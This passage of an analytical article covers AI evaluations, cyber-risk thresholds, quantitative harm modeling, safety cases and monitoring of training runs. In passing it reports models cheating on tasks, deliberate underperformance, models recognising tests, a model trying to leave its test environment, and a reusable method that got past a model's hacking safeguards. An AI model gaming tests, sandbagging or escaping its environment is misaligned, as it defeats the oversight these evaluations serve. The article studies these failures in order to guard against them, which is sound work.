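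The token budget alone can greatly affect a model's score. OpenAI cites a test on simulated networks in which the UK AI Security Institute raised the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens. Performance improved by up to 59 per cent and was still rising at the end, so the final score was a lower bound on what the model could do. OpenAI also suggests reporting the expected cost of each success. If an attempt costs $50 and works 2 per cent of the time, a success costs $2,500 on average, which is cheap for a gang that hopes to extort $1 million.

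Under the playbook, testers should also check for cheating, refusals, leaked answers, broken tasks and deliberate underperformance. METR first estimated GPT-5.4's time horizon at about 13 hours, but the estimate fell to about 6 hours when METR stopped counting successes achieved by cheating.

These rules would make scores easier to interpret. But OpenAI's list of what a report should contain doesn't include the decision at stake or the result that would change it, so a tester could follow the whole playbook and still produce a number that nobody uses. The playbook also doesn't cover tests of what models tend to do.

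### From a score to an estimate of harm

The chief executive in the example still doesn't know how much harm to expect from a model that solves 62 per cent of the challenges. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) criticises companies' safety frameworks for omitting this estimate. Because the companies measure a model's abilities but not the risk, they can't show how much their safeguards reduce the risk or whether those safeguards are sufficient.

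Murray and colleagues, a team led by SaferAI, built risk models for nine kinds of cyber attack. Each model combines the number of attackers, how many attempts each makes per year, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the damage from a success. The researchers first estimated these without AI, using past cases and data on real threats. They then asked how each would change if attackers had an AI model that could do particular tasks from two hacking benchmarks, Cybench and BountyBench. They combined the answers in a simulation that repeatedly drew values from the experts' ranges to produce a spread of possible harm.

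The method depends on experts connecting a benchmark task to a real attack. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) describes an earlier study by Murray in which experts looked at increasingly difficult tasks that an AI model could solve. For each level of difficulty, they estimated the chance that attackers with such a model would complete a given step of an attack.

For the example, suppose that experts have considered ransomware gangs, which lock a victim's files and demand payment, and that each successful attack causes $1 million of damage. Their invented estimates are:

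| Model's score | Gangs | Attempts per gang each year | Chance of success | Yearly damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 100 | 20 | 5% | $100 million |
| 50% | 100 | 25 | 6% | $150 million |
| 62% | 125 | 25 | 6.4% | $200 million |
| 80% | 200 | 25 | 8% | $400 million |

The company has decided to accept no more than $50 million a year in added damage, so it can release the model to everyone if the score is 50 per cent or less. Suppose also that the restrictions on hacking would prevent five-sixths of the added damage. At a score of 80 per cent, full release would add $300 million and restricted release $50 million, so 80 per cent is the highest score at which the company can release the model with restrictions. Critics who think $50 million is too much can dispute that figure directly.

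At 62 per cent, full release would add $100 million and restricted release about $17 million. So the company should restrict the model, even though its original system card described the same model as below the threshold.

The published estimates are much less certain than they appear in this table. Murray and colleagues found that the AI of the time increased the expected damage in seven of their nine scenarios, and that a model able to do every benchmark task would increase it considerably further. But they advise against using their exact numbers to make decisions. Their nine human experts estimated AI's effect in only one scenario. To make estimates on a larger scale, the researchers used language models to simulate experts and had one person check for implausible answers. The simulated experts predicted less total risk than the human ones, and the difference grew as the tasks became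 harder.

The human experts' estimates also varied more for harder tasks, so the method is least reliable for the most capable models. The estimates differed much more on the number of attackers, the number of attempts and the damage than on the chance of success. Much of the uncertainty is therefore about how criminals will behave, and testing a model cannot resolve that.

A rough estimate can be enough for a decision. Suppose that, at 62 per cent, the experts in the example agree on everything except the chance of success, which they put between 5 and 16 per cent. The added damage from full release could then be from $56 million to $400 million. Even the lowest figure is above the company's limit, so the company can rule out full release even if the experts disagree. The highest figure would rule out restricted release too, unless the company improved its safeguards enough to prevent seven-eighths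 of the added damage.

*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), a companion to the SaferAI study, describes less precise alternatives. One puts risks into bands that span orders of magnitude, which would suit experts who disagree this much. In another, researchers used more than 12,000 real incidents to help find the most expensive steps in an attack and measured how much AI reduced their cost. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) recommends combining several kinds of evidence because no single benchmark can show that a model has crossed an intolerable level of risk. It proposes doing this in a Bayesian network, a set of linked probabilities that analysts can update as results come in.

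### The rewritten line

The company can now replace the line in its system card with this entry, again with invented details.

| Element | Entry |
|---|---|
| Decision | The chief executive decides, on the safety committee's advice, whether to release the model |
| Options | Full release, restricted release or no release |
| Result favouring each option | Full release up to 50 per cent, restricted release above 50 and up to 80, no release above 80 |
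| Assumptions | The challenges cover the skills a ransomware gang needs; gangs can't get more from the model than the testers did; the restrictions prevent five-sixths of the added damage |
| Error rates | Reviewers rejected 2 of 64 apparent successes as cheating; a second team got the model to solve 3 of 20 challenges it had failed |
| Date | Results by 15 February for a decision on 1 March; new test by 1 June |
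| Result and action | 62 of 100 challenges solved; restricted release |

The company can use the second team's results to estimate roughly how much the first team missed. The second team succeeded on 3 of the 20 failed challenges it tried, or 15 per cent. If that rate holds for all 38 failures, the model could solve about 68 of the 100 challenges, which still favours restricted release. But the sample is small, and the true rate could plausibly be as high as 38 per cent, which would mean a score of about 76 and leave little margin below 80. The second team may also have missed some of the model's abilities.

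A company that adopts this format won't necessarily become more cautious. If the model had solved only 46 per cent even with a gang's tools and budget, the company would have released it to everyone. But readers would have known why, and which assumption to dispute if they disagreed.

### Safety cases

The hacking score is only part of the argument for restricted release. The company also has to show that its restrictions work, that it would notice criminals getting around them, and that nobody can easily steal the weights. A safety case uses these claims to support the main one, that the release will add no more than $50 million a year in damage, and gives the evidence for each. The method comes from safety-critical industries, as Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) explain in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposed that AI developers use it to explain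 why they think a system is safe enough to develop or deploy.

A safety case shows what else must change when one piece of evidence fails. Expert testers at the UK AI Security Institute found a single method that got past GPT-5.5's safeguards on all the malicious hacking requests OpenAI had supplied, and they built a tool to reuse it automatically. If testers did the same to the model in the example, the company could no longer claim that its restrictions prevent five-sixths of the added damage. Its argument for restricted release would then fail, even though the score of 62 per cent would still be correct.

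People can also produce an impressive safety case that the decision-maker doesn't understand. Barrett and colleagues think this is becoming more likely, because companies have less time to examine each case and increasingly use AI to write the documents. The researchers want decision-makers to state that they understand enough to decide, admit what they don't understand, and show that they can explain, challenge and revise the argument. They tried the method on a fictional robotics company considering an AI coding agent. They designed tests of the decision-maker's understanding but didn't give them to anyone, so it isn't known whether they work.

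On 28 September 2026, OpenAI extended the idea from releasing models to training them. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should have structured safety documents before they continue any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning. The company called full safety cases an "aspirational north star", because new abilities make AI harder to analyse than aircraft or nuclear plants. According to The Indian Express's *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, the guidelines propose tracking whether models recognise when they are being tested, with thresholds that would block further progress. They also recommend storing agents' records so that nobody can alter them, and using a monitoring system that can pause a run automatically.

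Mowshowitz reports in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* that the guidelines also call for staff to record dissenting views and for the research lead, the head of safety and the chief scientist to give approval. He thought the full list would be a great improvement but not a sufficient safety case for a very advanced system. He wanted the board and technical staff to have vetoes too, and OpenAI to treat an attempt at misbehaviour as an incident even if a safeguard stopped it. In the example, a model that tried and failed to leave its test environment would then trigger an investigation, even though it had done no damage.

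By November, OpenAI was using safety cases and required a safety review before a model moved from research to internal use, or from internal use to release. It acknowledged that this slowed releases. The company still writes and approves its own cases, although Apollo will examine some of the same claims in a four-month assessment and report which questions it couldn't answer.

### Thresholds that age or move

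A threshold can go out of date within months. Suppose that in June another company publishes the weights of a model as good at hacking as the one in the example. Criminals can use that model instead, so restricting the first one prevents much less damage. Murray and colleagues prefer to define limits by expected harm, which partly solves this problem because the company can keep its $50 million limit and recalculate the corresponding score. But each company could then use its rivals' releases to justify its own, and none would take responsibility for the harm they caused together.

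A cut-off also gives the company a reason to score just below it. Testers could use weak tools or stop after one attempt, and developers could train the model to fail this kind of challenge. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that researchers register the design of an uplift study with a government AI institute. The institute would keep the design in a secure archive and have independent experts review the methods before the study began. The same procedure would stop the company in the example from changing its tools or cut-offs after seeing the score. Registration wouldn't reveal that a model had been trained to fail, so an outside team should also choose some of the challenges and try to retrain the model to solve them.

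Companies can rewrite their commitments, as Anthropic did when it dropped its promise to pause. Publishing a threshold can't prevent that, but it lets readers see when the company changes it. A law could go further by requiring that any new threshold apply only to models the company hasn't yet tested. Legislators could pass such a rule without agreeing on the right threshold, and a company could still correct a bad one before testing its next model.

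### Tests without a decision

Developers can't set thresholds for dangers they haven't thought of. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model trained for long tasks that, during limited internal use, failed in ways the company's existing tests hadn't revealed. OpenAI paused access, used the failures to design new tests, improved the model's training, and added monitoring that follows a whole series of actions rather than judging each separately. It then restored limited access.

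OpenAI had no particular failure in mind when it began, so it couldn't have said in advance what result would lead to a pause. It could still act because someone was watching and had the power to stop the work. People who run exploratory tests need that authority, or direct contact with someone who has it, even if they don't need a threshold. Their work also improves later tests, since it is one of the few ways to check Barnett and Thiergart's assumption that testers have considered every relevant danger.

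Some tests are worth running because they show whether other tests can be trusted. Uplift studies use harmless tasks in place of dangerous ones, so Vaccaro and colleagues want researchers to show first that results on the harmless task predict results on similar tasks. The harmless task might, for example, have to account for more than a quarter of the variation in new data. Companies need such evidence to defend the assumption that their tests measure dangerous skills, even though a study like this wouldn't decide any release.

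Tests can also guide research and forecasts. Mayne wants funders and researchers to use them to decide which threats deserve more work. Many people make these choices at different times, so one threshold wouldn't suit them all. Measurements of long-term trends, such as METR's time horizons, are useful for the same reason.

A company shouldn't use these tests as evidence that a model is safe to release unless it can justify the assumptions behind that claim. Barnett and Thiergart apply this condition to evaluations generally, though they think companies should probably run evaluations even when they can't meet the condition. A company that looks for unknown dangers and finds none can report how long it looked, what tools it used and what it didn't try.
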